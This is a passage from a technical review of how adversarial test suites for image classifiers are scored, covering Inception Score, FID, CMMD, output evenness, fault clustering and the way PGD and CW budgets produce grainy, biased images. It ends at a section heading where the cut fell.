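Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, introduced the Inception Score to judge image generators. It needs only the generated images and the Inception classifier:

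IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the list of probabilities that Inception gives to its labels for image x, and p(y) is the average of those lists over the whole set. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first list is from the second. The logarithm of the score splits into two parts:

ln IS = H(p(y)) − average over x of H(p(y|x))

H is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. The score is therefore high when Inception gives one label most of the probability for each image and that label varies across the set.

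A few hypothetical suites show how these two parts combine. If Inception gives one class probability 1 for every image and the labels are spread evenly over ten classes, the score is 10. If it does the same but the label is always "frog", the score is 1, the lowest possible value, even if every image is a flawless photograph of a frog. If the labels cover ten classes evenly but Inception splits the probability for each image equally between two of them, the score is 10/2 = 5. A suite spread evenly over five classes, with every image classified at probability 1, gets the same score.

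The Inception Score is therefore not independent of output impartiality. Impartiality uses labels from the model under test, while the Inception Score uses Inception's, so the overlap depends on whether the attack affects both networks. If an attack pushes both networks towards labelling most images "frog", impartiality and the Inception Score fall together. Reporting these drops as separate losses of balance and naturalness would count the same problem twice.

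The score also doesn't depend on whether Inception's label is right, so an adversarial image that Inception confidently mislabels contributes as much as a clear photograph. Real images can also score low if they have little variety. Harel-Canada and colleagues applied the score to frames from a car's front camera. Most of these presumably show a road, so even the unaltered frames would probably score low.

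Salimans and colleagues found that the score correlated very well with human judgement of generated images, but they advise using about 50,000 images because part of the score measures diversity. A set of 100 images cannot score above 100, however varied it is. Chong and Forsyth (2020), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, prove that a finite sample gives too low a score on average, by an amount that differs between generators.

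BRISQUE and NIQE are older scores based on how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. NIQE measures how far these patterns depart from those in a collection of clean photographs, while BRISQUE uses a formula fitted to people's quality ratings. Both can flag noise, blur and heavy compression, but they don't check the content, so they may pass a sharp picture of a purple lizard and fail a genuine but grainy night photograph.

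### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A program feeds both sets to Inception and keeps 2,048 numbers per image, called features, from the layer just before the network chooses a label. It then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set. With r for the reference set and g for the generated or altered one,

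FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr( Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the average features differ, and the second grows when the features spread differently around their averages.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)². For means of 0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

The formula gives the true Fréchet distance between two normal distributions, and it uses only means and covariances. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking FID* that it can miss other differences. They started with two identical clouds of points in two dimensions, then split one into four clusters and moved these further apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The formula returned 0 at every step. They also ran three standard normality tests on the Inception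 features of 30,000 photographs, and all three strongly rejected normality. This is unsurprising, because Inception learned to sort images into 1,000 classes, so its features should form clusters.

Resizing and compression can change FID considerably, so a tester should use the same resizing method and file format for both sets of images. This is especially important for CIFAR10, whose small images usually need enlarging before they go into Inception.

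### The seeds as the reference set

Harel-Canada and colleagues interpret FID as distance from the original images, so a lower value means a more realistic suite. One of their example suites has an FID of 0.10 and an Inception Score of 1.97, and another has an FID of 2.96 and an Inception Score of 1.48. The second suite looks clearly worse, consistent with both scores, but Harel-Canada and colleagues describe both suites as noticeably distorted.

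The distorted suite's FID of 0.10 is far lower than the roughly 8.3 that BigGAN, a strong image generator of its time, scored on CIFAR10 in Chong and Forsyth's experiments with 50,000 images. The lower score does not mean the suite beat BigGAN at realism, because each image in the suite was an edited copy of a seed, whereas BigGAN had to generate new images.

FID against the seeds cannot exceed the average squared feature distance between an altered image and its seed, apart from a correction of about 1% for a suite of 100. This is because the squared Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of the two sets can achieve, the FID formula never exceeds it, and matching each altered image with its own seed is one such pairing. An attack that barely moves the features will therefore get a good FID whether or not the result could occur in the world, and realistic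 rain that moves them a lot may get a bad one.

FID also ignores labels. If an attack turned every 3 in a suite into a perfect 8 and every 8 into a perfect 3, FID would stay near zero because the set as a whole would look the same, even though every changed image would have the wrong label.

The score does detect severe damage. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared their suites with those from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a generator for driving scenes, and report average FID scores 458 and 3,887 times "higher" for their own. They presumably meant "lower", since only lower scores would support their argument. The two older generators had turned many road scenes completely white, and rejecting such images doesn't require a subtle measure.

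### One hundred images and 2,048 features

A tester who wants to measure naturalness might instead compare the suite with real photographs that are not its seeds. The size of the suite then becomes a serious problem. The covariance matrix is 2,048 × 2,048, but 100 images can vary around their average in at most 99 independent directions. The estimated matrix therefore has rank 99 at most and contains no variation in the other 1,949 directions, even if real images vary there.

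Suppose, as a simplified case, that the features were independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a tester compared this exact distribution with 100 images drawn from it. The correct distance is 0, but the formula gives about 3,200, nearly all of it from the covariance term. The error with real images has the same cause but is much smaller, because Inception's features are correlated and vary less.

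Using the seeds as the reference hides much of this error, because two nearly identical sets lack variation in nearly the same directions. At 100 images, neither choice of reference makes FID a good measure of naturalness, because FID against the seeds mainly measures how far the attack moved the features, and FID against other photographs contains a large sampling error.

Giving every suite the same number of images doesn't remove the error. Chong and Forsyth show that for N images

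expected FID ≈ true FID + K/N

where K depends on the generator. They trained two generators of identical design, and which one had the better FID depended on N. Their remedy uses the straight line in 1/N. They computed FID for 15 sample sizes of at least 5,000, all drawn from a pool of 50,000 images, then fitted the line and extended it to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an unlimited supply of images. As a check, they used the same method to predict the FID at 100,000 images, and the predictions came very close to the measured values. They call the extrapolated score FID∞. It needs far more than 100 images.

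### Kernel distances and other feature networks

The alternatives to FID replace the covariance matrix with a kernel, a function k that returns a high number for similar feature vectors and a low one for different vectors. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a set X and a set Y is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The first two averages run over pairs of different images within each set, and the last runs over pairs with one image from each set. If the sets come from the same distribution, the expected result is zero. If images resemble others in their own set more than images in the other set, the result is positive.

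In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski and colleagues (2018) applied this to Inception features with a polynomial kernel and called the result the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). CMMD, from Jayasumana and colleagues, uses CLIP features and the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) with σ = 10, and multiplies the result by 1,000 for readability. Neither score assumes normality, and both are unbiased, meaning that finite-sample errors cancel out on average.

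An unbiased score can still be noisy. Chong and Forsyth suggest that KID's relatively high variance is one reason few people adopted it. With a small suite, either score can fall below zero by chance. The guarantee of no bias also assumes that the two sets are independent samples, but a suite is not independent of its own seeds. The last average in the formula would include every altered image paired with its nearly identical seed, which lowers the distance. For MMD scores, too, the reference set should contain real images that the attack did not start from.

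The choice of network matters as much as the formula. Inception was trained on roughly one million images, each with one prominent object. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) cites a finding by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that patterns resembling ImageNet classes strongly influence FID. They proposed using CLIP features instead, and Stein and colleagues proposed features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Different networks can produce very different rankings. In a comparison in *BRICS* (2023), the generator Projected GAN had the best FID and Inception Score but the worst FID when it was computed with CLIP features.

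This sensitivity is a particular concern for attacks on ImageNet classifiers, because these attacks may add faint features of other ImageNet classes. Those features could raise or lower FID without visibly changing the image. CLIP is probably less exposed to an attack designed for a classifier, but it is also a neural network that attacks can fool.

Harel-Canada and colleagues left MNIST out of their naturalness measurements because Inception was trained on photographs that generally have a foreground and a background, while MNIST's digits are preprocessed white strokes on black. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which helps with varied web pictures, but *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, cautions that CLIP's features lack the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomy and disease.

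Retraining the feature network is one way around this problem. *CLUE* (2025) measures FID on endoscopic images of the ear with an Inception network fine-tuned on images from that field. A tester could do the same with digits, as long as the feature network is not the model under test, because the attack was built to distort that model's features. FID values from a retrained network are not comparable with published ones.

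### Agreement with people

Early evidence on these scores was encouraging. Salimans and colleagues reported close agreement between the Inception Score and human judgement, and Harel-Canada and colleagues chose FID partly because its inventors had reported the same for it. Results from newer image generators are less encouraging. Jayasumana and colleagues cut short the refinement process in Muse, a text-to-image model, to get worse pictures. For each of 1,633 prompts, they generated one image with full refinement and one with shortened refinement, and three people judged every pair.

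| | Full model | Shortened model | Which looks better by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 92.5% | 6.9% | Full |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 | Shortened |
| FID∞ | 20.16 | 17.19 | Shortened |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 | Shortened |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 | Full |

FID∞ is also wrong here, so sample size was not the cause. KID uses a kernel and does not assume normality, but it fails too, which suggests that the Inception features are at fault. Still, the experiment covers only one pair of models, and the scored images came from a different set of captions than the images people judged. It shows that FID can contradict a large majority of raters, but not how often this happens.

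A second experiment is closer to adversarial testing. Jayasumana and colleagues converted generated pictures into the internal code of an image-compressing network, replaced each code element at random with probability 0.2, and converted the result back. The pictures became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Attacks such as DiffAttack and ACA also alter the internal code of a generative model, so FID is a risky choice for judging them. It works better for ordinary noise and blur, which it tracked accurately in earlier tests.

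The raters in these experiments judged generated images rather than adversarial ones, so CMMD's good result may not carry over. Researchers could check this directly with the human ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected for seven attacks, by computing each score on the same images and comparing its ranking of the attacks with the raters' ranking. Seven attacks are few for a correlation, but it would be easy to rule out a score that rated NCF's garish recolouring as more natural than AdvPP's much subtler images.

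### Choosing scores for 100 images and for 10,000

With 100 images, human ratings should come first, because they are affordable and no automatic score in this section is trustworthy enough to replace them. Fazlija and colleagues paid roughly 4p per rating, so five ratings each for 100 altered and 100 real images would cost about £40.

LPIPS is still useful at this size because it scores each image separately. If the attack is supposed to leave the picture looking unchanged, the tester can sort the images by LPIPS and inspect those with the highest values. For an attack that adds weather or generates new scenes, a high value is not a reason to reject an image.

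CMMD is the most defensible score for the suite as a whole when the images are ordinary photographs. The tester compares the 100 altered images with several thousand real images of the same classes, excluding the seeds, then scores the unaltered seeds against the same reference set to see how much of the distance the attack added. The tester also scores a few hundred random batches of 100 real images in the same way to measure how much the score varies by chance. A suite that scores outside that range probably differs from real photographs somehow, but a suite inside it may be too small for a difference to show. The Inception Score is not worth reporting for a suite this small. FID is acceptable only for comparing attacks on the same seeds, and only under a name such as "feature distance from seeds".

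With 10,000 images, CMMD can remain the main score, and the tester can also compute it for each class. The tester should also score the images that fooled the model apart from those that didn't. If an attack succeeds on 30% of its seeds, the other 70% may have changed very little, and including them can produce a good score even when the successful images look unnatural. The reference images need the same mix of classes as the group being scored.

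FID is worth adding at this size if the team wants to compare its results with published work, but Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable value. Extrapolation helps only a little. With samples of 5,000 to 10,000, the fitted line has to extend beyond the data by the full range the data cover, compared with a ninth of the range for Chong and Forsyth's 50,000 images. A limited budget is better spent on having people rate a few hundred of the failing images, some chosen at random and some from those that LPIPS or another per-image score ranks worst. The random images give an estimate for the whole suite, and the others show whether the automatic score finds the images that people would reject.

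## Measuring whether the outputs are balanced

A tester can measure output impartiality from the model's predicted labels alone, without the human raters or feature network needed to measure naturalness. Harel-Canada and colleagues use an ecological index, proposed by E. C. Pielou in 1966, that measures how evenly the plants or animals in a sample are divided among species. In testing, the predicted classes take the place of the species.

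### From predicted labels to a score

The tester takes the same number of seeds from each of C classes, runs the model on the altered images, and works out pₖ, the share of predictions that name class k. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where a class with no predictions adds nothing. The logarithm of a share is never positive, so the minus sign keeps H from being negative. As in the Inception Score, entropy is largest when every share is equal, here 1/C. Each of the C terms is then (1/C) log C, and they add up to log C. Dividing by this maximum gives the evenness

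J = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log C

which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the base of the logarithm.

Suppose a ten-class model gives 45% of its predictions to one class and spreads the other 55% equally over the remaining nine, about 6.1% each. Using natural logarithms, the large class adds 0.359 to the entropy and the nine small ones together add 1.537, for a total of 1.897. Dividing this by the maximum, log 10 = 2.303, gives an evenness of 0.82.

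That score seems high for a suite in which nearly half the predictions are the same. Predictions spread evenly over eight of the ten classes score 0.90, over five classes 0.70, and over two classes 0.30. Raising C to the power J converts a score into the number of equally common classes that would produce it, which is easier to interpret. A score of 0.82 corresponds to about 6.7 classes out of ten.

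The score means little unless the seeds are balanced. If 55 of 100 seeds were frogs and each of the other nine classes had five, a model that made no mistakes would score only 0.73. With balanced seeds, a perfect model scores 1, so any lower score comes from wrong predictions. For a continuous output such as a steering angle, the tester first has to divide the range into intervals.

### Misprints in the published formula

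The formula in the 2020 paper lacks the minus sign, so it gives −0.82 for the example above. A tester who copied it and kept the suite with the highest score would select the least balanced suite. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, repeats the formula without the sign.

Harel-Canada's thesis contains a different mistake, which reappears in *NPC* (2022), a paper on a coverage measure based on paths through a network. Both divide Σ pₖ log pₖ by (1/C) log(1/C). The negative signs cancel, but the result is C times too large, which gives 8.2 for the example. This version still ranks suites correctly, and the extra factor doesn't affect correlations as long as the number of classes stays the same.

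Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) also report an impartiality of 0.26 for one suite, which is impossible given the predictions they describe. The suite had 30 seeds for each of the ten digits, and after an attack designed to activate more neurons, 45% of the predictions were "8". The score would be lowest if all the other predictions were the same digit, and even then it would be about 0.30. If "8" was the most common prediction, as the paper implies, no other digit could have had more than 45%, and the lowest possible score is 0.41.

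The thesis reports a score of 0.7394 for what appears to be the same suite, with the same model, 30 images per class and the same 45%. Since 1 − 0.7394 = 0.2606, the paper probably printed the complement of the score. A score of 0.26 corresponds to fewer than two equally common classes, and 0.74 to about 5.5, so the suite was skewed, but much less than the paper suggests. The error does not seem to have affected the main results, because the paper's correlations between neuron coverage and impartiality match the thesis's to two decimal places for all six models they share.

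### What evenness misses

The score counts every prediction, including those on images where the attack failed, so failed attacks can raise it even when all the errors are the same. Suppose a tester attacks 18 seeds from each of ten classes, one of which is "frog", and the attack changes the prediction to "frog" for seven seeds in each of the other nine. It succeeds on 63 of 180 seeds, or 35%. With the 18 real frogs, that makes 81 "frog" predictions, or 45% of the total, while each other class has 11, or 6.1%. These are the same shares as in the earlier example, so the suite scores 0.82 even though every error is "frog".

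If a stronger attack turned every image into "frog", the score would fall to 0. A weak attack can therefore look more balanced than a strong one with the same bias. Comparing the evenness of two suites makes sense only if their attack success rates are similar.

One remedy is to count only the errors, and Guo and colleagues describe two measures that do this. The simpler one counts the classes that failing inputs cover, but a single failure is enough to cover a class. The other, from a coverage method called NLC, breaks ties with the entropy of the incorrect predictions divided by the number of classes, C. Because it divides by C instead of log C, its highest possible value is 0.23 with ten classes and 0.007 with 1,000, so values are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. Applying Pielou's formula to only the wrong predictions is simpler and gives the frog suite a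 score of 0.

Counting errors by predicted label still ignores which classes they came from. Suppose an attack always turns each class into the next one on the list, with the last turning into the first. The wrong predictions are perfectly even, yet only ten of the 90 possible confusions occur. To measure this, let qᵢⱼ be the share of all errors in which a seed of class i received the label j. The evenness over pairs is

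−Σ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ / log(C(C − 1))

with the sum running over pairs of different classes. For the attack that moves every class along by one, this is log 10 / log 90, or 0.51.

The table compares the three scores on five hypothetical ten-class suites, with seeds that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| What the attack does | Attack success rate | Evenness, all predictions | Evenness, errors only | Evenness over pairs |
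|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Turns 7 in 18 of the other images into "frog" | 35% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Turns frogs into "cat" and everything else into "frog" | 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Turns each class into the next | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Divides each class equally among the nine wrong labels | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair score cannot replace the others, because it gives the same 0.51 to a suite that collapses into "frog" and to one that uses every label equally. A tester should report evenness alongside the attack success rate and a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted one. Failed attacks fall on the diagonal. A column with many images off the diagonal shows a label that the model often predicts by mistake, and a row with most of its images on the diagonal shows a class on which the attack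 usually fails.

The table need not be completely even. Cats look more like dogs than like lorries, so even on ordinary photographs a good image classifier will probably confuse some pairs far more often than others. The tester can make a second table from the model's mistakes on unaltered images. If the attack fills a column that is nearly empty in the second table, the bias probably comes from the attack and is unlikely to matter much in ordinary use. Cells with many errors are a good place to check labels by eye, since an attack that redraws 3s as 8s would fill a cell with correct answers that are counted as errors because the images are still labelled 3.

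Small test suites limit all of these scores. Even if an attack produced all 90 confusions equally often in the long run, 100 errors would on average cover only about 61 of them, and the pair score would average about 0.89. With 1,000 classes, the outputs of 100 tests can include at most 100 of them, so evenness cannot exceed log 100 / log 1000, or 0.67. When there are fewer tests than classes, the tester can divide by the logarithm of the number of tests instead of log C, provided the tester reports the change.

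*NPC* reports that every adversarial example from its ImageNet attacks fell into one class, so every suite had the same score. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the paper left ImageNet out of its correlation analysis. In a case like this, a developer learns more from the name of that class than from the score.

### The argument for simply finding errors

Most researchers count failures without measuring how varied they are. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of coverage-guided generators report the number or proportion of generated inputs, usually those that reveal errors, while nine measure the diversity of the errors.

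Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that finding errors is the right goal. Testers of ordinary software use varied inputs because a bug could be anywhere in the code. When they are looking for a particular kind of bug, they do better with directed testing, which favours inputs that come close to triggering it. Wang and colleagues say that classifiers call for directed testing. A classifier does little more than multiply and add matrices, apply simple functions and pick the largest score, and its bug can be defined exactly as a wrong class scoring higher than the right one.

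They turn this description into measures of how close an input is to being misclassified. If fⱼ(x′) is the model's score for class j on an altered image x′, and i is the correct class, the margin score is

max over j ≠ i of [ fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′) ]

The margin is the score of the correct class's nearest rival minus the score of the correct class. It is negative while the model is right and positive once the model is wrong. If the correct class scores 6.0 and its nearest rival 5.2, the margin is −0.8. An alteration that changes these scores to 5.5 and 5.4 raises the margin to −0.1, so a directed tester would build on that alteration. A second measure uses the training loss instead of the margin.

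Both measures come in three versions. The forward version runs the model on every altered image. The backward version calculates the gradient once at the seed and uses it to estimate the effect of each alteration, which takes less computation but is accurate only for small changes. The mixed version runs the model for large changes and uses the gradient estimate for small ones. Each step of PGD makes the change that scores highest on the backward loss measure among changes of a given L∞ size.

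Wang and colleagues compared these measures with three diversity-based methods on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes. For each seed, they generated many altered versions, kept the one that a given measure ranked first, and altered it again, for up to five rounds. They counted how many of the resulting images the model misclassified. The directed measures produced more errors than the diversity methods, both with natural changes such as rotation, blur and brightness and with small pixel changes, where the diversity methods produced hardly any.

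This is good evidence that a tester who wants as many errors as possible should look for errors directly. The result is unsurprising, since the directed measures rank images by almost the same thing the experiment counts. The gradient-based measures also had an advantage on small pixel changes, because a good change could be calculated from the gradient, while the other methods were limited to 140 random ones.

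The experiment provides much less evidence about output impartiality. All the methods ranked altered versions of one seed at a time, so none of them could favour variety across the suite. All errors also count equally, so a method that produced 100 errors labelled "frog" would beat one that produced 60 errors spread over every class. The argument from simplicity is incomplete too, because a network uses few kinds of operation but has a great many weights, and errors can come from many different patterns in them.

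### The argument for variety

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, object to counting errors at all, because many wrong predictions have the same cause. Testers of ordinary software try to find as many distinct faults as they can, rather than as many failures. A test suite that exposes the same problem repeatedly wastes computing time and labelling effort. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of this from Yuan and colleagues, who found that existing generators tend to produce redundant errors with a limited set of transformations.

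To see whether variety helps, Aghababaeyan and colleagues needed a measure of it that did not depend on the model's predictions. They ran each image through VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept its internal features as a row of a matrix V. Their most successful measure, geometric diversity, is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

which is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1) instead, the two nearly coincide and the diversity falls to 0.01. Duplicates give 0, so the tester has to remove them first.

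In preliminary experiments, neither geometric diversity nor neuron coverage correlated significantly with the share of images that the model got wrong. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted distinct faults instead, geometric diversity correlated positively with the count, but coverage did not. So variety helped to find different errors but not more of them, which is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found.

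The two sides mainly disagree about what a test suite is for. If a team only wants to know whether any change within ε can fool the model on a given seed, one error for that seed is enough, and variety adds nothing. Variety is useful when the team plans to repair the model, because it will learn more from 30 different faults than from 300 copies of one. Even then, the evidence supports varied inputs rather than even outputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately avoided using the model's outputs because an inaccurate model's labels are unreliable, so their result does not show that a suite with higher evenness finds more faults.

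### Grouping errors into faults

Their method for counting faults is useful in its own right, and works as follows.

1. The tester collects the images that the model gets wrong, from both the training set and the test set.
2. VGG-16 turns each image into 512 features, and the tester adds two more numbers, for the true class and the predicted class.
3. A program called UMAP compresses these 514 numbers into far fewer while trying to keep similar images close together.
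4. A second program, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of points and sets aside any points that belong to none.
5. The tester tries several settings and keeps the one with the best-separated groups, then inspects some of the groups.

Each group counts as one fault, so a suite's fault count is the number of groups in which it has at least one error. For example, 40 errors count as 20 faults if they are spread over 20 groups, but only three if they all fall in three groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied the method to six pairs of model and dataset, including one with Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. The last column is the number of errors divided by the number of groups.

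| Images | Model | Accuracy | Errors | Groups | Errors per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 88% | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 85% | 11,296 | 137 | 82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 88% | 6,793 | 141 | 48 |
| CIFAR10 | 12-layer network | 83% | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet20 | 86% | 3,575 | 177 | 20 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |

If the groups are roughly right, counting errors overstates the number of separate problems by a factor of 15 to 109. The groups also separate errors that a table of confusions would combine. Each task has ten classes, so there are 90 possible confusions, but five of the six models have more than 90 groups, so at least one confusion must appear in more than one group. A model might mistake cats for dogs in one group because of grass in the background, and in another because of the animals' ears.

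The number of groups is still only an estimate that depends on settings such as HDBSCAN's minimum group size, and good separation does not prove that the errors in a group share a cause. Encoding each class as a single number also places class 3 closer to class 4 than to class 9, which has no meaning for photographs or clothes. These weaknesses matter less when comparing two test suites for the same model with the same groups than when counting the model's faults.

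A team can test whether the images in a group fail for a common reason by retraining the model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add 85% of the group's images to the original training set, retrain the model, and measure its accuracy on the remaining 15%. If the failures have a common cause, the retrained model should get many of these right. The team should also measure accuracy on the other groups, because an equal improvement across all of them suggests that the groups do not represent separate faults.

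The method needs some changes for adversarial examples, since Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped errors on ordinary images. An attack on the model under test may also disturb VGG-16, which could then produce similar features for altered images with different content. Taking the features from the seeds avoids this but ignores what the attack changed, so trying both would be sensible. A suite of 100 images will usually have too few errors to form dense groups, so a table of confusions is the better choice for a suite that small. With thousands of errors, the team can group them first and have people examine a few images from each group, which also shows whether the seeds' labels still apply.

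## Why standard attacks produce unnatural inputs and favour some outputs

Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe the adversarial inputs in most coverage studies as mostly unrealistic, and a tester looking at PGD images made with a large budget will probably agree. Neither PGD nor CW has a term for realism or for the choice of wrong label, which is why the images are speckled and so many are misclassified as "frog". A tester can find signs of both omissions in the finished suite.

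### How a gradient step spreads over the image

Let gᵢ be the effect of pixel value i on the loss. A small change δ raises the loss by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If no δᵢ may exceed ε in magnitude, each term is greatest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best small change therefore moves every value by ε, even values that hardly affect the loss, because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately. Harel-Canada and colleagues use this version of PGD, which steps by the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit in four steps from the seed and stays there.

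These small contributions add up. Suppose all 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image affect the loss equally strongly. If every sign is right, the contributions sum to 3,072 units. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving about √3072, or 55 units. The attack is then about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size, so it can fool a model that works well on grainy photos. The attacked image still looks grainy, because neighbouring values often have gradients of opposite sign. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels of sky or painted wall are nearly equal, but the objective doesn't penalise breaking that pattern.

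CW with the L∞ penalty has the same weakness. The penalty depends only on the largest change, so once one value has moved by 0.05, the solver can move all the others by up to 0.05 without increasing the penalty. The L2 penalty increases with every change, so the solver concentrates its changes on the values that affect the outcome most.

A tester can see this by subtracting each seed from its altered image and plotting a histogram of the differences. PGD usually produces tall spikes at −ε and +ε, while camera noise produces a single hump around zero. The histogram also shows the budget the attack used, which may differ from the intended one because many programs rescale pixel values before an attack. A budget of 0.1 on the rescaled values isn't a tenth of the range from black to white.

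### Norms and what people see

Suppose a tester makes two versions of a CIFAR10 image, one by adding 8/255 to every value and the other by randomly adding or subtracting 8/255 at each value. If no value leaves the legal range, both changes have an L∞ size of 8/255 and an L2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The first version looks slightly brighter and the second looks noisy, a difference SSIM would detect. Because the changes are the same size under either norm, an attack limited only by that norm keeps whichever raises the loss more. This is rarely the uniform brightening, because the effects of positive and negative gradients cancel when every value increases by the same amount.

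Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They measured two images from work by Engstrom and colleagues, who had fooled classifiers by slightly rotating and shifting photographs. The altered images look like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ, and the L2 norm of the change is at least 15.83. An attack that changed every value equally would have to change each by 0.29 to reach that norm, which is close to the largest budget that Harel-Canada and colleagues allowed. A norm limit strict enough to keep noise invisible therefore rules out many changes that look natural.

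To test the opposite direction, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw attacked images tuned to resemble the originals, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as the model. The changes in the two altered sets were similar or equal in size under the norm being tested.

| Norm and images | Size of the change | People's accuracy: unaltered | Tuned to resemble the seed | Tuned to mislead people |
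|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (number of pixels changed), MNIST | Under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, so the 3% mostly shows that changing a few dozen pixels is enough to redraw a digit. The CIFAR10 results are more relevant to attacks, because the program made both altered sets by gradient descent, raising the SSIM with the seed in one and lowering it in the other. The L∞ size of 0.1 is also the smallest budget in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments. People's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points even when the program raised the SSIM. Ordinary PGD is not designed to raise or lower the SSIM, so people's accuracy on its images would probably be between 36% and 79%.

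SSIM doesn't fully replace a norm. Sharif and colleagues show two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a copy of it with uniform noise added have an SSIM of only 0.77. They recommend that researchers use human studies as well as metrics to assess similarity.

The L∞ limit is defensible for handwritten digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, finds an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Noise that moves every pixel by 0.3 can have an L2 size of up to 8.4, so L2 can place the 9 closer to the 7 than a noisy copy of the same 7. The L∞ distance between the two digits is 0.996, because turning a 7 into a 9 means painting white ink on a black background, which an attack limited to 0.3 per pixel can't do. The limit offers much less protection for photographs, since the details that separate a cat from a dog are often moderate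 differences in shade.

### Budgets

The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR10 is 8/255. Harel-Canada and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.3, which is common for MNIST but almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR10.

Researchers pick budgets for different reasons. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, chose 38/255 because they needed many examples that fooled several models. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls 16/255 relatively large, but describes the resulting changes to its much bigger photographs as hardly perceptible. This description is the researchers' judgement of their own pictures, which is weaker evidence than a rating study.

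The table gives each budget in grey levels and the largest difference it can create between two pixels that were equal in the seed. It also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure from image compression. For values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 20 log₁₀(1/r), where r is the root-mean-square change, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. The figures are for an attack that moves every value by the full budget.

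| Budget | Grey levels out of 255 | Possible gap between equal neighbours | PSNR | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8 | 16 | 30 | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 16/255 | 16 | 32 | 24 | *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 51 | 20 | Harel-Canada and colleagues; Sharif and colleagues |
| 38/255 | 38 | 76 | 17 | Ozbulak and colleagues |
| 0.2 | 51 | 102 | 14 | Harel-Canada and colleagues |
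| 0.3 | 76.5 | 153 | 10 | Harel-Canada and colleagues |

The budget applies to red, green and blue separately, so a large one also changes colours. With a budget of 0.3, a mid-grey pixel with the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can become (0.8, 0.2, 0.8), a strong magenta, while the pixel beside it turns green. In the finished images this looks like coloured confetti, most obvious in plain backgrounds. If raters complain of grain in nearly every image, whatever the seed or class, the budget is the most likely cause, and running the same seeds at 8/255 is an easy way to check.

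A smaller budget also lowers the attack success rate. Raising the budget to reach a promised number of failures makes the test suite less useful, because a suite that changes pixels by as much as 77 grey levels mostly shows how the model handles conspicuous speckled noise.

### CW's confidence setting

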